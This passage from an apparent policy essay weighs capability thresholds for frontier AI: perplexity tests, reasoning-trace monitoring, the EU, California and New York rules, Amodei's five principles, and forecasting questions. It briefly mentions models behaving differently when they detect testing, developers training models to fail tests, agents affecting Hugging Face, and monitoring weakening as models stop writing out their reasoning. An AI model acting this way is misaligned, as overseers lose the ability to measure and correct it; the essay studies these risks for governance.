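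The suggested measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Calculating perplexity takes little computing power and almost no human judgement. However, developers can compare their figures only if they use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it up. Perplexity also measures general ability, so later training could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

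OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. Researchers currently read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Greg Brockman, the company's president, expects this monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

The proposal would meet the requirement about rivals if every leading developer accepted it, and it might supply a common trigger. It includes no numbers, judge or penalty, and it does not specify who may raise the limits. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). OpenAI has at least begun publishing its own perplexity figures, which others can use for comparison.

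Chinese developers are the hardest rivals to bind. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan for slowing AI needs a policy on China, and it identifies two such policies in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The United States could hold back Chinese development, for instance through export controls on chips, or it could negotiate shared limits. Amodei generally puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur. On that estimate, American companies would still be ahead after a 90-day delay, but four such delays would use up even a twelve-month lead if Chinese companies kept working.

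### A decision before the largest spending

A threshold is easier to keep if the developer applies it before training rather than after. The gain from carrying on is largest once the model is finished, as in the opening section's example.

Development itself can also be dangerous. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the companies released the models involved. A threshold that governed only sales would not have prevented them.

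Altman made a similar point in September. He said that the older company frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now also prepares safety cases before major training runs (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

A decision made before a model exists has to rely on a forecast from smaller models. OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do to Hugging Face, which suggests that such forecasts can be badly wrong. A developer could instead release the training budget in stages and test the model after each one. If it tests after spending 10 percent, it can still save the other 90 percent by stopping. The early limit would need to be lower than the final one, because the model will keep improving.

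### What binds developers now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By early 2026, Anthropic and 11 other companies had published safety frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. The Seoul promise was voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that promise, but no government could use the Seoul text to stop it.

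| | Main requirement | Can anyone use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Set thresholds and hold back a model that cannot meet them | Only the developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes, the European Commission, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | No; the state can seek fines |
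| Illinois' audit law | Outside audits | An audit can report a breach but not prevent a release |

The European Union has the strongest of these powers. Developers can use its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval in advance, however, so the Commission will usually be acting on a model already on sale.

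California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but only in the document the company submits under the law. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, and OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will prepare one document for the regulator and another for its real decisions. A developer also has a reason to promise less, since it can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for publishing a lenient one that meets the legal minimum.

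New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead follows California's approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' audits should make a breach easier to prove, which would raise *q* in the penalty example.

The US government can also block a model without a published threshold, by using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. A developer cannot plan for such a decision, and the public cannot tell whether the restriction ended because the model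 became safer or because the company negotiated well.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei was already asking for binding regulation in June 2026, when he wrote that transparency laws were not enough (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a law on frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise them:

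1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits evaluators with access like that of an employee.
4. Developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
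5. An agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

Together these would supply an outside judge, a common rule for American companies and an early decision point. The last principle matters most for thresholds, because the agency could act without having to show that a model posed an imminent danger. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with the regulations, which would raise the cost of a bad release.

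The outline leaves two of the six requirements largely open. It does not set the tests, though an agency could do so later, and it does not prevent the agency from relaxing a threshold when a popular model is about to fail. Moving the decision to a regulator removes the developer's power to rewrite the rule, but the FDA's handling of aducanumab shows that a regulator can also help rescue a product. thezvi adds that tests and audits have no force unless someone specifies what happens after a bad result.

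Others doubt that Anthropic would support such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, notes that the only federal bill the company had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. That would be a good test, since supporting a real bill would be a bigger commitment for the company than publishing an essay.

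Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the waiting period is too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Suppose developing a successor takes 180 days with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's. During a 90-day wait, the old model does half the work, and the new one then finishes in 60 days. The wait therefore extends development from 120 days to 150. But if the new model could do the whole job in 30 days, the same wait would extend development to 105 days. The wait therefore slows development only slightly now, but would slow it much more as AI research becomes automated, which is when Amodei wants the rule to work. Even then, a successor every 105 days would be faster than the 180 days it took before.

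### The case against fixed thresholds

A threshold can measure the wrong thing, as Yucca Mountain's groundwater condition arguably did. It can also go out of date. Under the EU's rules, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A critic quoted by Hot Air notes that today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and that California and New York set their limits at 10²⁶. The EU's old limit makes its rule cover more models than it needs to. An outdated test of ability is more dangerous, because a model may pass it after learning the answers.

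Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, raise a more basic objection. They argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a particular model will become, so judging models one at a time is bound to fail. In their view, companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval. If they are right, specifying the test more carefully will not help much. Their argument would support a general limit on progress, or a ban such as the one proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. But a ban on AI that surpasses human abilities also needs a measured trigger, so it does not entirely avoid the problem.

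Williams and Freund think it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused under its old policy, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment but relied on its exceptions, it would have been tempted to claim that each model added little risk even when that was untrue. They still worry that dropping the commitment makes a dangerous release more likely. They also object that the company largely evaluates its own work, and suggest modest but firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

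These arguments are strong reasons to let someone revise a threshold, but weaker reasons to let the developer do it while a model is waiting for release. An independent body could review the tests every six months, between models, and give each threshold an expiry date so that nobody has to defend an obsolete one. Gaming is harder to deal with. Experienced evaluators can look for signs that a developer has trained a model to fail a test, or that the model is behaving differently because it detects that it is being tested, but they will miss some of them.

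### Wording a forecast question

To forecast whether a threshold will be kept, a forecaster first has to save a dated copy of the promise, including the footnotes. The main text of Anthropic's old policy read like a firm promise to pause, but according to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the original let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If forecasters had been asked only whether Anthropic would keep its pause commitment, they would have been left arguing about whether using the footnote counted as keeping it.

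For the threshold in the measurement example, the question could read: "If the named evaluator reports that the model's average score over four runs of version 2 of the test is above 60, will the developer make the model available to the public before 1 July 2027 without the safeguards listed in its policy of 4 January 2027?" Whether the condition is met depends on the evaluator's published report, and the question is void if none appears by the deadline. It also has to be clear from the wording whether a restricted release counts. Under this wording, a release like OpenAI's initial one of GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations, would not count as public.

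The void cases need separate questions because a developer can avoid an open breach by never declaring the trigger met or by changing the rule first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that a model passes the threshold, a 50 percent chance that someone then declares it, and an 80 percent chance that the developer keeps its word after a declaration. The chance of an open breach is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 percent, but the chance that the model passes the threshold and nobody declares it is 20 percent. Someone who saw only the 4 percent would think the threshold much safer than it is. Forecasters should also estimate separately the chance that the developer will weaken the limit, the test or the required safeguards before the deadline.

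Forecasters can practise on simpler promises. Anthropic set targets of 15 December 2026 for publishing a policy proposal on government support for embedded evaluators, and 15 January 2027 for a framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)). Both are easy to check, but the company may publish an explanation instead of the January framework, so a forecasting question must specify whether an explanation counts. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the company's promise not to begin pre-training its next model before January. A good question on that promise would name METR's published reports as the evidence and specify how it resolves if they do not mention the date.
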